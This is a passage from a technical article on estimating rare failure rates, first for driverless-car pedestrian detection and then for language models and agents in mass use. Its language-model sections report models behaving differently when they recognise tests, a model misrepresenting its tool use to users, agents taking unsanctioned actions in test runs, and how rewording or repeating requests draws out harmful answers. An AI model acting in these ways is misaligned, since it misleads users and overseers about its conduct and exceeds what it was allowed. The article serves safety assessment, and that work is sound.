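This is the average of weight × failure over the tests. The tester can therefore use any Q that gives every demand on which the system could fail some chance of selection, and the estimate will be right on average. A poor choice of Q, however, makes individual estimates vary widely.

The frequency in use has to come from a source other than the tests. If people lie in the road ten times as often as the manufacturer thinks, every weight should be ten times as large, and the failure probability is 2 in 10 million. More tests would not reveal the error, because they measure only how the detector responds to a dummy. Such errors are easy to make with rare hazards. If the manufacturer got its figure from a log of one million encounters that included one person lying in the road, the upper confidence bound on the frequency is 4.74 per million, nearly five times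 the figure used.

A hazard that nobody thought to include causes a larger error. Suppose the detector also misses everyone who is crouching to change a tyre, which happens in one encounter in 100,000. This alone makes the true failure probability 500 times the estimate of 2 in 100 million. But there is a 99.5 per cent chance that none of the 500 ordinary tests includes such a person, in which case the estimate stays the same, looks just as precise and gives no sign that a hazard is missing.

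An assessor should therefore treat the 2 in 100 million as the contribution of one hazard. By the rule of three, the 500 ordinary tests without a miss show only that the detector misses fewer than about 0.6 per cent of people in all other encounters. A tighter limit would require the operating records.

### Finding the region where failures occur

The manufacturer in this example already knew which hazard to stage. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article by the Norwegian assurance company DNV, describes a procedure that also searches for the dangerous cases. The underlying paper, *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski et al., 2026), is by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and one author from DNV.

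Their first example is a simulated car that must brake to avoid hitting the car in front. A simple formula gives the combinations of speed and distance from which it can stop in time, assuming it can slow by 8 metres per second every second. The researchers then simulated a car that slows by only 3, so some supposedly safe combinations end in a collision. To find these combinations, the researchers fitted a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the results so far. The model predicts the outcome of each untested combination and how uncertain the prediction is, so the search can concentrate on uncertain combinations near the boundary between safety and collision.

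Dietrich and colleagues then draw a share α of their tests from the suspected failure region and the rest from the assumed operating conditions. The second group protects against mistakes in the search. Without it, a single failure on a demand that the tester almost never picked would have a very large weight and could dominate the estimate. With the mixture, the tester picks every demand at least 1 − α times as often as it occurs in use, so no weight exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − α).

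The weighted results are no longer simple counts of successes and failures, so the usual bounds don't apply. The paper uses this one instead:

bound = average + √(2V × ln(2/β) ÷ N) + 7W × ln(2/β) ÷ (3(N − 1))

N is the number of tests, V is the variance of the weighted results, W is the largest possible weight, and β is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. A good search makes the failures' weights small and similar, which lowers V and tightens the bound. Relying more heavily on the search raises W, which loosens the bound.

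In the second example, a simulated drone had to climb above 0.92 metres within a second, stay above that height, and never exceed 1.5 metres. The researchers ran one million flights, with α at 15 per cent and β at one in a million. Their bound on the failure probability was 1.38 per cent, compared with 1.43 per cent from ordinary sampling. The true value was about 1.37 per cent, according to 100 million further simulations. The search had missed some of the failures, but the mixture kept the missed cases within reach of the tests. (The published bound looks slightly too low. With these settings, the formula gives about 1.39 per cent even for a search that found every failure.)

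Failures in both examples were common enough for ordinary sampling to estimate their probability, which was 0.845 per cent for the car and higher for the drone. The advantage should grow as failures become rarer, provided the search still finds them, but these experiments don't test that. The car's figure isn't a collision rate for any real road, because the researchers assumed that every combination of speed and distance in the supposedly safe set was equally likely. DNV acknowledges that the bound depends on the simulator and the assumed operating conditions.

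### Training traffic to cause crashes

Traffic is much harder to search than a single speed and distance, because several drivers choose a manoeuvre many times a second. If a tester changes the probability of each choice, every step has its own ratio of P to Q, and the weight of the whole drive is the product of these ratios.

Suppose each ratio is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. Its average is 1, and the average of its square is 1.04. After 100 steps, the average squared weight is 1.04^100, or about 50, so for many purposes 5,000 weighted drives are about as informative as 100 ordinary ones. After 1,000 steps, the average squared weight is about 10^17, and the estimate is useless. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, warn that importance sampling can be severely inefficient in complex scenarios for similar reasons, so many methods handle only short scenes with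 few vehicles.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) reduced the problem by changing as few choices as possible. They built simulated traffic from records of human driving, then trained a neural network to decide when a surrounding car should do something dangerous, such as cutting in, and with what probability. At all other times the cars behaved as in the ordinary simulation, so the ratio was exactly 1 and added no variation to the weight.

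The network learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards they bring. Liu and Feng describe an obstacle to this that they call the curse of rarity. Dangerous events are so rare, and driving involves so many variables, that most of the data contain almost no information about these events. Each adjustment depends on an average over many examples, and if only one in a million is informative, random variation in the others obscures its effect. Under simplifying assumptions, Liu and Feng prove that discarding the uninformative examples would reduce the variance of that average by a factor of at least a million in this case. They also point out that the problem gets worse as cars become safer, because there are fewer dangerous events to learn from.

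Koopman's argument about surprises depended on a heavy-tailed distribution, with a great many kinds of rare event. Liu and Feng argue that the shape of the distribution is not essential, because even a single kind of event can be hard to learn from if it is rare enough and the driving environment is complex enough.

Feng and colleagues therefore trained the network only on moments when a crash could happen within a short time, so they call the method dense. In one comparison, this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps from the training data. The network learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

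The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent.

| Setting | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
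| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The first row shows how uneven weights reduce the speed-up. The trained traffic produced 3,210 crashes per million tests, about 20,000 times the 0.158 produced by ordinary traffic, but the speed-up was only 2,100-fold. Ordinary traffic needs about 30 crashes to reach this precision. The trained traffic needed about 290, because some crashes counted for much more than others.

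A network that causes more crashes doesn't necessarily give a better estimate. When Feng and colleagues let the network learn from traffic that it was already controlling, crashes in training rose, but the weighted crash rate came out too low. They got the right rate when they instead collected the training data with a fixed rule for choosing manoeuvres.

For the last two rows, a real Lincoln running Autoware, with working steering and brakes, drove around physical test tracks while a computer added virtual cars to its surroundings. The much larger numbers for ordinary traffic are estimates of how much testing the same precision would have required, since nobody could run 25 million laps.

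Feng and colleagues describe their estimates as unbiased, meaning that on average they match the results from the ordinary simulated traffic. They checked this for the first row with 234 million ordinary simulated tests and found agreement on the overall crash rate, the types of crash and the difference in speed at impact. But the simulation covered mainly road layout and moving vehicles, so a car that cannot see in snow would get the same crash rate as one that can. Feng and colleagues suggest adding weather and other factors later.

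### Whether the simulator is right

The main objection to all these methods is that they measure failures in a simulated world. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that checking a simulator against the real world doesn't solve this, because the check covers only the driving software used during the check.

Suppose a company's software has almost exactly the same accident rate in the simulator as on the road. The company then changes the software. With a probability of one in 100 million, the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The old version never did this, so the company had no reason to model how people would react, and its simulator may show no accident. The earlier comparison of simulator and road accident rates was correct, but it doesn't apply to the new version.

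Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues worked at Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and self-driving technology, and were proposing their own mathematical rules for safe driving as an alternative to statistical testing. Their example proves that a simulator validated for one version of the driving software may be wrong for the next, but it doesn't prove their broader claim that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the software itself, because the difficulty depends on the precision required. They wanted the simulator to be accurate to within one in a billion. For a claimed failure probability of one in a million, missing a failure with a probability of one in 100 million would change the result by only 1 per cent.

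The best way to check a simulator is to compare its results with real outcomes, as Liu and colleagues did for their traffic simulator, TeraSim. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash data. The mix of crash types and locations also resembled that of real crashes in Ann Arbor. The developers designed the traffic model to reproduce real driving statistics, including those for dangerous events, so the match may partly reflect that design. Still, many simulators are never checked against real outcomes at all.

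The comparison covers human drivers among other human drivers. Liu and colleagues then added Autoware to the simulated traffic, the kind of software change Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had warned about. From about 3,500 simulated drives, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware would have 3,010 crashes per million miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. They did not measure Autoware's crash rate on public roads, and the match between simulated and real crash rates for human drivers cannot confirm the Autoware estimate.

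There is some reason for caution about the rate of 3,010 crashes per million miles. The 2023 experiment used an earlier version of Autoware at the same urban test track, and its results imply about 1.4 crashes per million tests in ordinary traffic. The two rates would agree only if each test were less than a metre long. The newer software, different virtual traffic and different driving tasks may explain the gap, but an assessor who had only one of the figures could badly misjudge how safe Autoware was.

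The evidence better supports using the simulator to find faults. In one simulated drive, Autoware planned a path around a car that had edged into a roundabout, then got stuck. The researchers reported the problem and Autoware's developers fixed it. In another, Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection for a car that was facing a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic signals. The software's manual already listed this limitation. Developers can confirm such a fault by reproducing it or inspecting the program, even if they don't know whether simulated traffic triggers it as often as real traffic would.

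Using real cars or recorded driving in tests removes some of the uncertainty. Testing a real car on a track shows how its brakes and tyres perform, but not how other drivers would react to it. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing test cases from a very large study of everyday driving, aiming for a set that represents real driving and also covers high-risk cases. This makes the starting situations more realistic, but once the automated car does something the recorded driver did not, testers still have to model how everyone else would respond.

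A company with a large fleet could test the simulator's predictions more directly. It would record the simulator's predicted crash rate before each software release and compare it with the rate on the road afterward. Accurate predictions for several releases in a row would be evidence that the simulator also works for changed software, which is the point in dispute. A company with a fleet as large as Waymo's could do this within months for injury crashes, but not for deaths.

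### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses on real roads also provide evidence about crashes, without requiring a simulator or a list of hazards. They are much more common than crashes, and analysts can measure how close each one came to being a crash. One measure is the time between a pedestrian leaving a spot and the car reaching it. A gap of two seconds is usually harmless, half a second is alarming, and zero is a collision.

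Extreme value theory provides a way to extrapolate from the small gaps to zero. Suppose the analyst counts every gap under one second as a near miss, and lets y be the amount by which the gap falls short of one second. For many distributions, if the threshold is strict enough, the chance that the shortfall exceeds y is approximately:

(1 + ξy ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

This is the generalised Pareto distribution. The scale σ describes the typical size of a shortfall, and the shape ξ describes how quickly large shortfalls become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A collision is a shortfall of a full second, so the analyst fits the curve to the near misses and reads off its value at y = 1.

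Suppose a fleet records 200 near misses in a million trips, with an average shortfall of 0.15 seconds. If ξ is zero, then σ is 0.15 and the chance that a near miss becomes a collision is e^(−1/0.15), or 0.13 per cent. Multiplying by 200 gives 0.25 collisions per million trips, so the analyst has an estimate for an event that probably hasn't happened yet. The next table shows how the estimate changes if ξ is slightly different and the average shortfall stays the same.

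| Shape, ξ | Chance that a near miss becomes a collision | Collisions per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.009% | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.13% | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.39% | 0.78 |

The highest estimate is about 43 times the lowest. With 200 near misses, the 95 per cent margin of error on ξ is about ±0.14, so the data could not rule out any of the three. Reducing the margin to ±0.02 would take nearly 10,000 near misses. The analyst could collect more near misses by counting gaps of up to two seconds, but many of those would be routine crossings, which may follow a different curve.

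Even 10,000 near misses won't help estimate the collision rate if collisions have different causes. The fitted curve treats a collision as a near miss that went slightly further. This is reasonable for a car that detects pedestrians but sometimes brakes late, since it will often stop just in time and occasionally just too late. But if the detector misses a person entirely, the car doesn't brake, so these failures don't produce a similar range of near misses. If this happens once in a million trips with someone directly in front of the car, it adds one collision per million trips, four times the middle estimate in the table, and may add no near misses.

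Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar objection to counting disengagements. They expect the relation between "almost an accident" and an accident to break down in difficult, rare cases, but they offer no data. An assessor can check part of this by comparing the causes of the fleet's near misses with those of any crashes it has had, including minor ones. If most near misses involve late braking and most crashes involve people the detector never registered, the curve mostly reflects late braking rather than the detection failures involved in most crashes.

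## Estimating rare failures of language models in mass use

Popular language models receive so many requests that even very rare failures can happen every week. OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Assuming each user makes ten requests a week, the total is 12 billion. The table shows how often failures of different probabilities would occur at that volume, and whether a test of 10,000 representative prompts would reveal them.

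| Failure probability per request | Expected failures per week | Chance that the test shows at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 million | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 12,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 12 | 0.001% |

If the test shows no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, which still allows 3.6 million failures a week. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take 3 billion prompts without a failure, about a quarter of a week's use. If the true failure rate were one in a billion, there would be about twelve real failures a week, but a judge that wrongly flagged one good answer in a million would raise about 12,000 false alarms.

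Twelve failures a week would not matter if they were clumsy sentences, but they might if they were workable instructions for a weapon. For failures that serious, developers need to estimate rates far lower than they can measure by counting failures in a test.

### Forecasting the worst query

The same query may produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. They measure this probability for a small set of test queries and use the highest values to forecast the maximum in a much larger set. This resembles extrapolating from near misses to collisions. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 will usually get a safe answer in a test, but it is closer to failure than one with a probability of one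 in a billion.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. This is roughly what a developer should expect from the worst of n queries. The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the share of queries above a high score falls exponentially as the score rises. The logarithm of that share then follows a straight line. One query in n has a score of at least ψ when:

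ln(1/n) = aψ + b

The developer fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Solving for ψ and converting back to a probability gives:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

Here k is −1/a and C is e^(b/a). Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The values of −ln Q are 13.8 and 9.2, so the factor is two-thirds, which gives these forecasts.

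| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A test that took one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have shown no failure at all.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The models they tested were older versions of Anthropic's Claude. To save computation, most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other ways.

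Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all the combinations tested, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If those two figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler curve fitted to all the test queries. This is an advantage because an underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

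A smaller experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained key information about the substance. The average error was only a factor of 1.5. In 75 per cent of cases, the method also correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

A developer may care less about the worst query than about whether any answer will be harmful. If query i has elicitation probability pᵢ and the model answers each query once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

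1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of getting at least one harmful answer can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce one. If each of a million queries has a one in 100,000 chance, at least one harmful answer is practically certain. Jones and colleagues forecast this chance for up to 500,000 queries. When they started from 1,000 queries, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

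Nobody has checked such forecasts at the scale of mass use. Extrapolating from 1,000 queries to 12 billion spans seven orders of magnitude, while the experiments covered at most about three. The fit also depends on only ten points. In the example, if the second measured value had been about 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 1 in 340 instead of 1 in 60.

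The forecast also fails if future queries differ from the tested ones. Jones and colleagues assumed that both came from the same distribution and that people seeking harmful answers did not adapt to the model. For example, a curve fitted to English queries can't predict how often the model will give harmful answers in a language in which it rarely refuses.

### Measuring the chance of one harmful answer

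Measuring a one in 10,000 probability that a query produces a harmful answer takes tens of thousands of answers to that query with ordinary sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number with importance sampling. The method draws answers from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and about 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

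Their ordinary sampling also showed that a single answer per request reveals little. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models with publicly available weights. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests when they took only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when they tried each request 10,000 times. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1 to 27 per cent.

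Another model judged the answers, so the result for Llama holds only if false alarms were very rare. With 10,000 attempts per request, wrongly flagging one safe answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm for 63 per cent of requests, even if every answer were safe.

Angell and colleagues then had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested model. The rewordings changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Ordinary sampling supported the high estimates, but 5 in a trillion is too low to check that way. The estimate could also be that low because the altered model never gave the kinds of harmful answer that the original would. The exact size of the jump is therefore doubtful, though the probability clearly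 depends on wording.

They also used 30 per cent of the reworded requests to forecast the highest probability in the other 70 per cent, and the forecasts were accurate. This was an easy test, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and a random split of 25 rewordings per request puts some version of nearly every request in both groups. The result is good evidence that the method can forecast for new wordings of familiar requests, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for new requests.

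### Estimating a rare output across many inputs

A different problem is to estimate how often random inputs would produce a given output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, studies this in models small enough that brute force gives the right answer. The models had one, two or four layers and always chose the most likely next token, a word or part of a word. For each of eight kinds of random text, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find how often each token came out. They then tested how well several methods could estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion using only 65,536 runs each.

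Two of the methods used importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that produced the chosen token. The others used what Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation. These methods record the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to it, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the token, even if none of the recorded inputs did.

The better of the extrapolation methods splits each record of internal activity into two uncorrelated parts. It combines the first part of each record with the second part of every record, so 65,536 records yield 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial ones. The method works well if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

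Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still thought extrapolation was worth pursuing, because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the failure. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the input contains a secret 30-character password. A search will almost certainly not find the password, but an analyst who understood the mechanism could calculate how likely random text is to contain it.

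In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), Parulekar and Liu questioned how Wu and Hilton's 2024 study had scored the methods. For the rarest tokens, the importance sampling methods often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero, which the scoring rule could not handle. Wu and Hilton had therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer could not do this, because the true probabilities are what they are trying to find. Parulekar and Liu replaced the scoring rule with one that accepts zeros and lets the evaluator decide how heavily to penalise underestimates.

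They also proposed a new method that breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. It starts with a population of possible internal states, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If it keeps one state in ten in each of nine rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1^9, or one in a billion.

With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, the new method had the lowest error on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the older recombination method on the two-layer model. When the penalty for underestimates was much larger, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model might prefer that bias, even though it would mean investigating some risks that turn out to be negligible.

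These methods are far from supporting a claim about a commercial service. Parulekar and Liu used the same tiny models, random inputs and single-token outputs as the earlier study, and say that performance at modern scale is untested. Their method can also find internal states that no actual text would produce. The "true" values are themselves uncertain for the rarest outputs, since 4.3 billion inputs produce a one-in-a-billion output only about four times.

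### Predicting failure rates from real conversations

A company that already runs a chat service has records of what its users ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses such records to predict a new model's failure rates.

The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and a grading model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, so the researchers can compare the predicted rates with the observed ones.

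The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. Across 60 comparisons from three of the releases, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so any method that gets their order roughly right will have a high correlation.

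A harder baseline to beat is the assumption that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It did better than the baseline for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9.

The simulation also predicted whether a rate would rise or fall better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the usual tests on the same kinds of misbehaviour. This is good evidence that ordinary conversations predict everyday failure rates better than difficult prompts do.

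The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since addressed the likely main cause, and predictions for later models could confirm whether they have.

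Calling the GPT-5.4 figures forecasts requires some caution. The researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes, but used a method that had been changed after the model's release. They also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. The rates may differ for those groups.

Even a large simulation is likely to miss the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues designed their search for new kinds of misbehaviour to detect those occurring in at least 3 in 100,000 replies. They note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is about 10 per cent. They suggest oversampling riskier conversations and reweighting the results, as in importance sampling.

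Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so the study also tested estimates based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private data. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in about 64 per cent of cases. An outsider could therefore roughly estimate common failures, at least for chat services with similar users.

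Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other programs that may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses, and read-only access to network services.

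As a test of the simulation's realism, another model had to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. It chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Without the extra material, the figure was 11.6 per cent. With the material, the model could therefore barely tell the two apart, but a realistic-looking continuation can still leave out the unusual response that would have led to a failure.

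### Why a test count is not a deployment rate

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. That is about 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. The agents had internet access and ran with their safeguards turned off.

The interval covers only the uncertainty about the rate under the test conditions. The difference between the test and ordinary use could be much larger. If one in 1,000 of customers' agent runs resembled the test, those runs would contribute about 8 unsanctioned actions per 100,000 runs overall. The test provides no direct estimate for the other 999. A service that keeps its safeguards on might have no runs like the test.

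The interval also assumes that the 122 runs were independent. Suppose, for illustration, that they were repeated attempts at 12 tasks, with a correlation of 0.2 between attempts at the same task. The design effect would be about 2.8, making the 122 runs equivalent to about 43 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 3 to 20 per cent.

The count is still useful because, even at the lower end of either interval, unsanctioned actions were not extremely rare under those conditions. Repeating the same runs with the safeguards on would show how much they help, which matters to an operator deciding whether to rely on them.

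### Models that recognise tests

A language model may respond differently if the prompt looks like a test. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways.

| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Model classifies the conversation as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model's reasoning states that its alignment is under test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
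| Model reasons about how it is being overseen | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The second row's figures for conventional tests come only from alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as its developers intend. For the first row, a separate copy of the model read each finished conversation and classified it as a test or real use. It relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved school assignments or users trying out the model.

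How much this distorts a failure rate depends on how the model's behaviour changes when it identifies a test. Suppose that it classifies 98.9 per cent of tests and 5.38 per cent of real conversations as tests, and never misbehaves in those cases. Its failure rate in tests would then be only about one eighty-sixth of its rate in use. But a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. If it avoided failures only in the 26.8 per cent of test runs where it mentioned being tested, and failed at its usual rate in the rest, the measured rate would be about 27 per cent too low. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right, and a model may also detect a test without mentioning it.

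If a model recognises a test, its measured failure rate could also rise, for instance because it treats an obviously artificial task as a game in which no one can be hurt. A failure rate from a recognisable test is therefore not a safe upper or lower bound on the rate in real use.

Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues. All three measures for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of their values for real ones. That comparison used GPT-5.2 to continue its own conversations, which is the easiest case. A new model continuing another model's conversation might detect that the earlier replies were not its own.

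### Users who look for failures

Some users deliberately try to make language models fail. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that reliability can be assessed for harmless use, while security requires an analysis of a malicious opponent. Zhao also separates reliability from security. In a chat service, harmless and malicious users send requests to the same model, so an overall failure rate combines failures from both groups.

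A user can make a rare failure likely just by repeating a request. If a harmful request succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a user who sends it 10,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. To estimate the risk from such a user, the developer needs to know both the failure probability per request and how many attempts the service allows.

Users also learn from each other. Suppose one wording appears in 12 of a week's 12 billion requests and causes a failure about half the time, or about six times. If somebody publishes it and 10,000 more people try it the next week, failures rise to about 5,000. Failures of this kind are then more than 800 times as frequent because the operational profile has changed, even though the model is the same.

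Replayed conversations capture only part of this behaviour. They include past attempts to misuse the old model, but those users had adapted to its weaknesses and may try different methods on the new one. OpenAI's sample also leaves out Temporary Chats, which people who want to hide their activity might prefer. A rate predicted from ordinary traffic should therefore come with a separate assessment of how much effort a determined user would need to cause a serious failure.

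### Agents that fail together

The mass-use calculation at the start of this section gives an average number of failures, which is the same whether failures are spread evenly or arrive all at once. The consequences may be very different, though. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues warn that their assumption of independent tasks does not hold for agents whose outcomes depend on each other through memory or tools.

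Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a damaging action on any day. The agents could fail independently, or they could have so much in common that either all of them fail or none does.

| | Independent agents | Fully linked agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a day without failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of 100 days without failures | practically zero | 90% |
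| Failures on a bad day | a handful | 1,000 |

The linked agents will probably run for months without a failure. After 100 days, the company has 100,000 agent-days without a failure, but only 100 independent observations if the agents are fully linked. In that case, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 100, whereas it would give 3 in 100,000 if all the agent-days were independent.

Real agents will usually fall between these extremes. Copies of the same model share its weaknesses, and they may read the same faulty document or pass mistakes to each other in messages. Williams and colleagues mention that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so an outage in a widely used tool could affect thousands of agents within minutes. Their simulation would not show such a cluster of failures, because it replays each conversation separately. A company could look for one by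 interrupting a shared tool in a closed test environment and counting how many agents misbehave at the same time.

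## Deciding on use with an incomplete profile and keeping it valid

Operators usually have to decide whether to use a system before they know how it fails in every condition. Suppose a town wants to run a driverless shuttle with the imaginary pedestrian detector, which missed 364 people in a million recorded encounters and has no records from snow. The town will accept one collision with a pedestrian per 200,000 encounters. The shuttle has a conventional emergency stop, controlled by a laser scanner, which prevents 99 per cent of the collisions that misses would otherwise cause. If every miss would otherwise end in a collision, the detector can miss up to 100 people for each collision the town accepts, or 500 people per million encounters.

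### Comparing the bound with the harm

For the recorded mix of conditions, the upper confidence bound on the miss rate is 4.0 per 10,000, so the detector meets the limit. But suppose 1 per cent of encounters in the town happen in snow. The records don't rule out that the detector misses everyone in snow. Allowing for this adds 100 misses per 10,000 encounters and raises the bound to 104, about twenty times the limit.

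The town has five options.

| Decision | What the town would need |
|---|---|
| Accept the shuttle in all weather | Snow in no more than about 1 in 10,000 encounters |
| Restrict it to snow-free conditions | A way to stop the shuttle before at least 99% of encounters in snow |
| Add a safeguard | An emergency stop that fails in snow no more than once in about 9,300 encounters |
| Gather more data | About 280 encounters in snow without a miss |
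| Refuse | No affordable way to do any of these |

Restricting the shuttle would take about as much data from snow as measuring the detector, because the town would have to show that the shuttle recognises snow. Showing that it does so 99 per cent of the time takes about 300 snowy occasions without an error. The town could collect either kind of data with a human driver at the wheel. In both cases the occasions have to be independent, so 280 encounters during one snowfall would be much weaker evidence.

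The town also has to decide whether its limit applies to the average encounter or to each condition separately, which is not a statistical question. The bound is 11.2 misses per 10,000 at night under street lamps and 105 at rainy junctions. Both are over the limit, but the million encounters include so many in daylight that the average passes. If the limit applies to each condition, the shuttle can run only in dry daylight, but if it applies to the average, people who walk at night bear most of the risk.

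More data would not make the rainy junctions acceptable. With ten times as many encounters and the same rate of misses, the bound would fall from 105 to about 63, still far above 5. More data helps when a system may be good but its record is too short to show it. At the rainy junctions, the detector already looks bad, so the town would do better to slow the shuttle down or route it elsewhere.

The calculation also depends on the emergency stop's 99 per cent figure, which has to hold for the people the detector misses rather than for pedestrians in general. Dark clothing may be hard for both the camera and the laser scanner to detect. If the emergency stop prevents only 90 per cent of the collisions that follow a miss, the detector may miss no more than 0.5 people per 10,000, a limit it exceeds even in daylight.

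### Judging the whole system

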